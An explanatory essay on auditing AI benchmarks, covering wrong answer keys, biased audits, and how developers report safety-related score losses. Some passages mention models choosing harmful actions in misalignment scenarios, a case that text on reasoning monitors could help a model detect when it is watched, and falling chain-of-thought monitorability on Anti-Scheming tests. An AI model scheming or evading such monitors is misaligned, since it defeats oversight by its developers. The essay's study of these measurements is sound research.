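OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that came close to blind labelling. Five software engineers reviewed each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. They formed a judgement from the task, its tests and the reference solution before seeing any automated analysis or any model's attempt. They found 249 broken tasks, while a parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. But the engineers saw only 286 tasks, selected by an automated filter that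 had examined the models' attempts, so the selection of tasks was not blind.

Labellers should also answer each question before they see the marked answer. When Chizhov and colleagues had Gemini check HellaSwag, they told it which ending was marked correct. It chose a different ending as the best in only 1.1% of questions, but seeing the marked answer may have made it less likely to disagree.

Raw agreement between labellers can be misleading when a label is rare. If two people each flag a random tenth of the items, they will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both leave the item unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

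κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two people who labelled 100 HellaSwag questions for Chizhov and colleagues agreed 89% of the time on whether a question raised an ethical concern. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.41. A developer with an alpha this low should calculate the net loss on items with objectionable answers separately from each person's labels. If it is 14 items with one set of labels and 3 with the other, the developer still doesn't know how much of the gap comes from those answers.

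### Errors in MMLU

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, reported the most detailed check of MMLU's questions. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all. For each question, they checked in turn whether the wording was clear, the options were clear, exactly one option was correct, and that option was the one marked correct. They searched for each question's original source, and for other trustworthy sources if they couldn't find the original.

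Weighting the subjects by size, they estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error:

| Error | Share of MMLU | In 100 virology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | 4 |
| Wrong option marked correct | 1.42% | 33 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 |
| Any error | 6.49% | 57 |

Professional law accounts for about 30% of the estimated errors, because it has 1,534 questions and the experts found faults in 18 of the 100 they checked. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on a small sample from one subject.

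Virology was by far the worst subject, with only 43 sound questions out of 100. Many of the wrong answer keys were on fairly easy questions, such as what a pandemic is, so Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when MMLU's makers extracted the questions from a textbook. The other biology subjects were much better, with five faulty questions in the experts' sample of high-school biology, two in college biology and none in medical genetics. Virology's errors complicate tests of a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because virology is the MMLU subject closest to the filter's target.

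The errors change a model's score. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on those without errors, which implies about 30% on the faulty ones. Gema and colleagues report that the model rose from 16th place to first, but this exaggerates the change because the first ranking covers dozens of models and the second only ten.

Experts did not always agree on whether a question was faulty. Among the five subjects with the most consistent problems, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.67 in virology.

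Models can now do part of this work. In 2024, the models Gema and colleagues tried either missed many errors or raised too many false alarms. Newer models seem far better at finding wrong keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. Those 63 are 1.2% of the questions, close to the earlier estimate of 1.42%.

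Methods that use only the probabilities a model gives to each option do less well. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several on 373 questions that Gema's experts had also checked, and reports that each method found only two to four of the nine faulty questions. It recommends using these methods to decide which questions people should read first.

### When unlearning a mistake lowers the score

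On a question with a wrong key, a model loses the point for knowing the answer. Suppose a model knows the true answer with probability k and otherwise guesses among four options. It picks the option marked correct with probability

(1 − k)/4,

which is 25% if it knows nothing and zero if it always knows the truth.

Wrong answer keys can therefore hide part of a filter's effect. If a filter reduced a model with perfect knowledge to guessing on the same 100 virology questions, the model would lose about 32 points on the 43 sound questions but gain about 8 on the 33 with a wrong key, which would offset a quarter of the loss.

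A model trained on cleaned data can lose a point for a correct answer if the baseline learned the same mistake that is in the answer key. Suppose a web page misstates how a virus spreads, the test's author copied the mistake into the key, and the baseline learned it from that page. A filter removes the page, so the new model learns the correct answer from a textbook that the filter kept, and its answer is marked wrong because it doesn't match the key.

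In the invented example, the baseline chose the marked answer on 36 of the 60 items with faulty keys, while guessing would have produced about 15 matches. It had probably learned the same mistakes or seen the key itself. To find out whether the new model improved, the developer can rescore both models with corrected answers. If the number of correct answers rose from 15 to 22, the new model did better on the same items where its score fell by 8.

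Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this reversal to find wrong keys. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they fitted a curve for the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The weakest models match the answer key with probability c, and an arbitrarily strong model does so with probability d. Land and Bikel fitted each curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often, and the item is suspect.

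GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspect items had a wrong key. This figure therefore partly measures whether models agree with other models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had human experts check the items flagged by a related method, which selects questions that models with high total scores tend to get wrong. Across nine benchmarks, the experts confirmed problems in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

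Neither method is reliable on filtered models. Truong and colleagues assume that a single ability underlies all the answers, and filtering deliberately breaks that assumption. If the panel included many models that were strong in general but had not been trained on virology, sound virology questions would look faulty. The evaluator should use unfiltered models instead.

In coding benchmarks, the equivalent of a wrong answer key is a unit test that rejects correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task never clearly asks for. GPT-5.2 passed anyway, and its reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A filter that happened to remove those release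 notes from the training data would lower the score without making the model worse at programming.

Wrong answer keys can't explain much of the 1.71-point fall on MMLU in *Deep Ignorance*. Gema and colleagues estimate that about 200 MMLU questions have them. If the strongly filtered model had scored 20 percentage points lower on all 200, that would account for 40 of the 240 correct answers it lost.

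### What HellaSwag measures

A benchmark item can have the correct answer marked and still test the wrong ability. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini to check HellaSwag and found grammatical errors or typos in 30.9% of the opening scenes, 24.1% of the correct endings and 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. In 85.1% of questions, at least one wrong ending made no sense regardless of the scene. In 8.0%, more than one ending fitted equally well.

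Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, scored 62% overall, 65% on items where the wrong endings contained errors, and 38% on items where the correct ending was incoherent.

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the opening scene and asked the models to choose an ending anyway. On average, 68% of their choices stayed the same. Llama 3.2 1B scored 47% without the scene, only 15 points lower than with it. All ten models got the same 18% of questions right without the scene. A lower HellaSwag score may therefore mean that a model has become worse at spotting clumsy text, rather than at working out what happens next. To find out which, an evaluator can test the baseline and the filtered model with and without the scenes. If the gap between the two models is just as large without the scenes, the loss has little to do with following them.

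The 85.1% figure warrants some caution because the two human annotators agreed on only 40% of the questions when they looked for nonsensical endings, which is worse than chance. Gemini agreed with one annotator 79% of the time and with the other 47%. HellaSwag clearly contains a lot of bad text, but estimates of how much vary with the annotator.

### Why labelling only the lost items misleads

An audit of a score gap needs to count the questions the new model gained as well as those it lost. In the invented example, the new model got 169 questions wrong that the baseline got right, and 78 of those are ordinary. An auditor who read only those 169 would conclude that 46% of the damage was to useful ability. But the new model also got 72 ordinary questions right that the baseline got wrong, so ordinary questions account for only 6 of the net loss of 80, or 7.5%.

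The bias reverses if the auditor checks only the lost items and drops the faulty ones. Suppose the old and new models are equally good, each gets 100 items right that the other gets wrong, and a tenth of each 100 have a wrong answer key. Dropping the faulty lost items leaves 90 lost and 100 gained, so the new model appears better by 10 items.

Published audits often start with the items that models got wrong, because this saves work. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit limited to items that at least one of several strong models had missed. Three other models then reviewed those items. The report acknowledges that this method can't find faults in items that all the strong models got right. Such an item might have a wrong answer key that every model has memorised.

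OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. Those 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark, but the true share could be higher because nobody checked the other 362 tasks. Overly lenient tests would be more common among the tasks that o3 passed.

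Starting from failures is a reasonable way to repair a benchmark but a poor way to compare two models, because the faults the auditor finds depend on which items one of the models failed.

### Fixing the labels in advance

A developer who chooses exclusions after seeing the results can explain away almost any loss. Suppose a filter damaged ordinary ability, with 105 ordinary items lost and 45 gained. The developer reads the 105 lost items, finds clumsy wording in 60, and excludes those as invalid. That leaves 45 lost and 45 gained, so the reported net loss is zero. This would be easy on HellaSwag, since Gemini found a nonsensical ending in most of the questions. Each exclusion might be defensible by itself, and the developer could be acting in good faith.

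Excluding items can also change what a test measures, even when the rule for excluding them is fair. HellaSwag's questions come from video captions and from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides. Chizhov and colleagues warn that removing every faulty question would remove most of the video captions and leave a narrow test about how-to guides. A developer who excludes items should therefore report what kinds of questions are left.

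Correcting an item is sometimes better than dropping it. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined a test of medical calculations and suggested keeping some of the faulty questions but changing their correct answer to "N/A". The prompt would tell the model that it should abstain on some questions. These items would then test whether a model notices that it can't answer, which matters in medicine.

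The best protection is to settle the labels and exclusions before anyone scores the new model. The developer writes down what counts as target knowledge and as an objectionable answer, which group takes priority when an item fits two, which items the analysis will exclude, and how large an ordinary loss must be to matter. The labellers then label the whole test, and the developer publishes the labels or gives a dated copy to someone outside the team. If someone finds a new fault later, the developer can correct it for both models and report the corrected result next to the original.

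A less formal rule can also be independent of the results. O'Brien and colleagues chose the WMDP-Bio shortcut items by testing three models unrelated to their filter, so they could not have picked the items to make the filter look better.

Fixed labels still depend on someone's view of what is undesirable. A developer could decide in advance that all of biology is target knowledge, and every lost biology question would then count as a success. People would also disagree about whether a frank question about drug use is objectionable or useful health information. If the developer publishes the definitions, the labels and both models' answers, a critic can move disputed items to another group and recalculate the losses.

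Few benchmark papers do even the simpler part of this audit, which is to compare results statistically. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends using statistical methods to compare models and analysing the models' errors. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, it reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

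## How developers report and interpret drops

An item audit requires both models' answers to every question, which developers rarely publish. They usually publish a score for each benchmark and a sentence on how much the difference matters, but sometimes they publish only the sentence.

### A "minimal" safety tax

Tice and colleagues compared two ways of making a model behave better. One was the filter that removed most talk of AI from the training text. The other left the text unfiltered and added synthetic documents, such as stories and news articles, in which an AI has a tempting chance to misbehave but doesn't take it. These documents made up about 1% of the text, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in the second stage, midtraining. The team also tried two smaller versions that each added about 500 million tokens of these documents, one only in midtraining and the other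 only in a short extra stage at the end.

Every model then went through the same fine-tuning. These are the scores in per cent, and the last row averages the rounded scores above it:

| Test | Baseline | AI talk filtered out | Documents added throughout | Added in midtraining | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 83 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
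| GSM8K (mathematics) | 35 | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA | 66 | 65 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (letters within words) | 33 | 28 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49.3 | 47.9 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.4 |

Tice and colleagues report an average loss of 2 to 4 points from the added documents. They call the safety tax "minimal" and the effect on general capabilities "marginal", and expect minor changes to the method to fix the loss. The largest average loss is closer to 4.6 points. The published figure of 4 seems to come from subtracting two rounded averages, 49 and 45.

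"Marginal" poorly describes some of the individual results. The model with documents added throughout training lost 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA. Guessing would score 50% on PIQA, so the model lost more than two thirds of the baseline's advantage over guessing. Tice and colleagues note that the losses vary between tests and mention PIQA. But they also write that MMLU stayed "largely consistent", although both cheaper versions lost 6 points on it, about ten times the standard error from the choice of questions.

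They suggest that the losses come from disturbing a finely tuned mixture. DCLM's developers chose this web text partly for its results on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding almost anything else might lower those scores. The results fit this explanation quite well. With documents added throughout, the seven losses sum to 32 points, 29 of them on those four tests. The filtered model, whose replacement text was more DCLM, lost only 3 points on the four combined. Training a model with 1% harmless synthetic text on other subjects would test the explanation directly. If it is right, that model should lose about as much as the one with documents added throughout.

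The way the models answered may also have affected the PIQA result. The baseline scored 66% here, while the baseline from the same pretraining run scored 76% in *Deep Ignorance*, so later training or a different test set-up had already changed the result by 10 points. Chance differences between training runs are another possible explanation, but Tice and colleagues say they could not afford repeat runs to measure them.

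The benefit to the developer also matters. The team measured misalignment as the share of two-option scenarios in which the model chose the harmful action. Before fine-tuning, the added documents lowered this share from 45% to 9%, while filtering lowered it only to 31%. After fine-tuning, adding the documents at the end worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% against 13.2%) and reduced scores on the general tests by about 2 points instead of 4.6. A developer could therefore add the documents at the end, but would have to accept or repair the loss on MMLU.

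### Knowledge that no test covered

Filtering out discussion of AI lowered scores by only 1.4 points on average, and half of that drop came from CUTE, a spelling test with no obvious connection to AI. Tice and colleagues also raise a concern that these scores don't capture. The filtered model has seen almost nothing about how an AI might behave when the stakes are high, and they think it is probably ignorant of the considerations involved in deceptive misalignment, where an AI hides its real aims.

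None of the seven benchmarks would detect this. MMLU has a machine-learning subject, but it makes up less than 1% of the questions. If the model's accuracy on those questions fell from 53% to chance, its total MMLU score would drop by about 0.2 points. A user who wanted help with AI safety research or advice on AI policy could notice a large loss that barely affects the average.

Some of the knowledge about AI that a model loses through filtering might be worth losing. Tice and colleagues note that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is monitoring it, and they see a case for filtering out that text. To report the loss properly, a developer would need two sets of questions about AI, one on what the filter should remove and one on what a useful assistant should still know.

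### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same synthetic documents in a training process closer to a commercial one. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (roughly 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about misbehaving AI. A third copy skipped this step. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and question answering, using reinforcement learning but no safety training.

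The three models performed as expected for their size on GPQA Diamond and a set of Codeforces programming contest problems, and did not differ significantly. OpenAI's write-up does not include the scores or the number of attempts per question. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so if the models scored around 80% with one attempt per question, the standard error of a difference would be 4 points. A loss as large as the worst average in Tice and colleagues' table could easily have gone unnoticed. Repeated attempts would reduce the error.

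The effect on behaviour mostly shrank as the tests became less like the training documents. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In ordinary conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples behaved about equally well, and both matched or outperformed the model that had skipped this training step. In tests where the models carried out tasks, the three models' averages were statistically indistinguishable.

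OpenAI suggests that training on text about misalignment of either kind may make the subject more salient to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens about something else would show whether the subject made a difference or only the extra training did.

These results don't contradict Tice and colleagues, who used no reinforcement learning of this kind and tested mainly on questions close to their documents. But they do affect whether a 2-point loss should count as marginal. The loss is worth accepting for a large and lasting improvement in behaviour, but not if later training removes that improvement. Later training might also repair the loss, but OpenAI reports general scores only for the finished models, so it's unclear whether there was a loss to repair.

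### What model reports say about filtering

Developers usually publish a report, often called a model card or system card, with a new model. In its 2023 report on the open model Llama 2, by Touvron, Martin and colleagues, Meta explained why it had not filtered toxic text heavily. Meta reasoned that keeping this text would leave the model useful for more tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and would avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups from the data. It also expected safety training to need fewer examples. Longpre and colleagues' results on toxicity detection support the first reason, but Meta did not publish benchmark scores for a filtered Llama 2.

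More recent reports tend to mention filtering as a safety measure and say little about its effects:

- In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI lists hateful content, violence and information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons among the material it filtered out.
- Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, meant to make harmful output less likely.
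- OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), on two models that anyone can download, explains that the company reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters, with a focus on hazardous biology.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mentions safety classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content.
- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

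None of these passages gives the share of text removed, the filtering threshold, or a comparison with the same model trained on unfiltered data, so a reader can't calculate a score gap, let alone work out what caused it. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), which describes a filter for open training data, had already warned that aggressive filtering may harm performance and that few studies had examined the effects.

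OpenAI published one indirect comparison for gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that the company cut several biology-related datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. The two models did about equally well on general tests such as GPQA, so if the cut had removed much knowledge, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology. The team trained both models not to refuse, so that refusals would not distort the result, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability.

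Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains. The same evidence suggests that biologists lost little from it. But differences in size or training between gpt-oss and o4-mini could have hidden an effect in either direction. Halving a dataset is also much milder than removing every document on a subject, because a fact that appears in many documents will usually remain in the half that is kept. The result is therefore weak evidence about a strict filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, or about the CBRN filters that OpenAI had reused.

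### Refusals that count as correct answers

For tests of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI calculates a second score that counts refusals as correct. The purpose is to avoid underestimating a model that knows an answer and withholds it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both scores for three tests of laboratory knowledge, each with a threshold based on the performance of human experts:

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals correct | Threshold |
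|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (faulty lab procedures) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

The choice matters only on the third test, where the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. That test has 60 questions, so the scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, a difference of 16 refusals or evasive answers. To reach 80%, the model would have to answer 10 of those 16 correctly. Guessing among the four options would get about 4 right, for a score of 70%. If the model did as well on the 16 as on the 44 questions it answered, it would score 86%. GPT-5.4 Thinking and two earlier models also crossed this threshold only when refusals counted as correct.

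Counting refusals as correct is a cautious way to test whether a model might be dangerous, but it is misleading as a way to measure how much ability the model lost through safety training. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so more refusals can look like more knowledge. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and attributes the large jumps in the model's scores mostly to safety training.

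A third option is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI made one for gpt-oss through further reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This comes closest to measuring what the model knows, but the extra training can itself damage the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's earlier o1 model scored higher on two chemistry and biology tests with its safety measures than without them. A developer who treats the version without refusals as the undamaged baseline could therefore underestimate the safety tax.

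### When a developer blames the test

Safety scores can also drop, and developers sometimes attribute the drop to a flaw in the test. OpenAI measures how well a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking did somewhat worse on this measure than the older GPT-5 Thinking, with large drops in two groups of tests. One drop came entirely from a test called Anti-Scheming, and the other was in a group called Memory.

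OpenAI staff read cases that had been scored as false alarms or misses by the second model. In many of the Memory cases, GPT-5.4 had openly used a planted hint in its reasoning, and the second model had correctly flagged this. The test counted the flag as a false alarm because the hint had not visibly changed the final answer. OpenAI concluded that the Anti-Scheming drop looked more like a limitation of the test than a real decline, but it was less sure about the Memory drop. It plans to leave both tests out of future system cards until it has improved them.

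The faults are probably real, but they may not have caused the drop. The tests could have been just as faulty for GPT-5 Thinking, and the card does not describe a similar review of the older model's errors. OpenAI also notes that GPT-5.4 wrote much shorter reasoning on exactly these two tests. That points to a real decline, because shorter reasoning generally makes misbehaviour harder to detect. Running the corrected tests on both models would help settle the question.

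Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said it took the trend seriously. This is a reason to keep publishing results from a disputed test, with a warning, until a better one is ready, although it doesn't prove that the earlier drop was real.

### Choices that change the size of a gap

The same model can look almost unharmed or badly damaged on two sets of tests that both seem reasonable. With documents added throughout training, Tice and colleagues' model lost an average of 1 point on MMLU, IFEval and PopQA, but an average of 9 points on ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA.

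The format of the answers can have a similar effect. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from a virology test. When OpenAI asked for the single correct option, o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which made the test, asked for every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The question sets differed slightly, but the easier format probably hid most of the difference between the models.

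When the gap between two models is small, the scoring rule can determine which one scores higher. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, tends to give long answers higher scores, so OpenAI adjusts for length. GPT-6 Astra beats the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra by 1.3 points with the adjustment but loses by 1.8 without it. OpenAI publishes both sets of scores.

The developer also chooses how strict the filter is, as Chen and colleagues did at Anthropic, and can report the setting with the smallest drop in scores. The developer decides whether to score the model with or without its safeguards. Claude Fable 5 scored 56% on GPQA Diamond with them and more than 90% without them.

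### How small is negligible?

Developers have good reasons to accept a small drop. Ordinary updates also make models worse at some things. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, for example, even though it scored 1.9 points lower than GPT-5.2 on the hard version of HealthBench. More training or a better data mixture may make up for a small loss, while a safety problem can be much harder to fix after release. Repeating a pretraining run to measure a one-point difference also takes compute that could be used to improve the model.

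A critic can reply that the people who call a loss negligible are usually not the ones affected by it. An average drop of 1 point may not matter to most users but may be a serious loss for a virologist or a forum moderator. Developers also choose the tests. It is therefore fair to ask for evidence when a company says that users lose nothing because of its filter.

Nobody can prove that no user loses anything, because there are too many possible uses to test and every measurement has some error. With an equivalence test, a developer can show that the loss on a particular benchmark is probably below a stated limit. Critics can reasonably ask for such limits on the subjects closest to the removed text, as well as on general exams. A developer can reasonably call a loss "negligible" if it is below a limit set before the results came in. Tice and colleagues set no such limit, so "marginal" is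 their opinion of the numbers, but they published the score on each test, so readers can form their own.

### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM as a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how its makers built and scored it, how the testers ran the model, the results, comparisons with humans or other baselines, and how the developer interpreted the results. Reviewers grade each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. They grade only the reporting, so a report that fully describes a bad test can still get good grades.

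Several criteria would help a reader interpret a score gap:

- The report identifies the version of the model tested and whether it had the same safeguards as the public version. If the developer tested only a different version, full credit requires an estimate of how its capabilities differ.
- It lists the safeguards active during the test and, where relevant, how far refusals affected the result, for instance by giving the number of refused questions.
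- It gives a margin of error and the number of times the developer ran the test.
- It gives results under other important conditions, such as with different levels of safeguards, or states that there were no such tests.
- It explains which scores would indicate a dangerous capability, and whether the developer decided this before running the test.

The first two would make it much easier for a reader to separate refusals from lost knowledge. The margin of error helps less, because STREAM's criterion covers repeated runs of the test, not repeated training runs. The criterion on other conditions comes closest to requesting both a filtered and an unfiltered model, but a developer can get full credit without training a second model by explaining why it ran no such comparison. Even that explanation would improve on the filtering statements in the model reports, which leave readers to guess.

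Reed and colleagues used STREAM to review the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 8 were fully satisfied by at least one report, another 8 were only partially satisfied, and 7 were not satisfied at all. Among other things, the reports lacked sample questions, full details of how the testers got the best performance out of the models, and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

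The documentation for individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest, because each company left out different things. The best-documented test at least partially met 5 of 19 applicable criteria in the Gemini report and 11 of 20 in the o3 report. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no confidence intervals, so each could have improved its report by including what the others did.

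The review covers three reports from spring 2025, all published before the STREAM standard existed. Reed and colleagues had helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own idea of a good report. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment. They chose reports that were among the most detailed, and they have the impression that reporting has improved over time. The GPT-6 Astra card fits that impression, at least in its treatment of refusals.

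STREAM was designed to help outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous, and it does not cover general benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be fairly easy to extend to other risks, such as cybersecurity. To cover the performance lost to filtering, it would also have to require developers to report the share of text removed, the rule for replacing it, and a matched baseline's scores on ordinary subjects. Currently, a developer could meet every applicable criterion without reporting that its filter had lowered the model's score in high-school biology.
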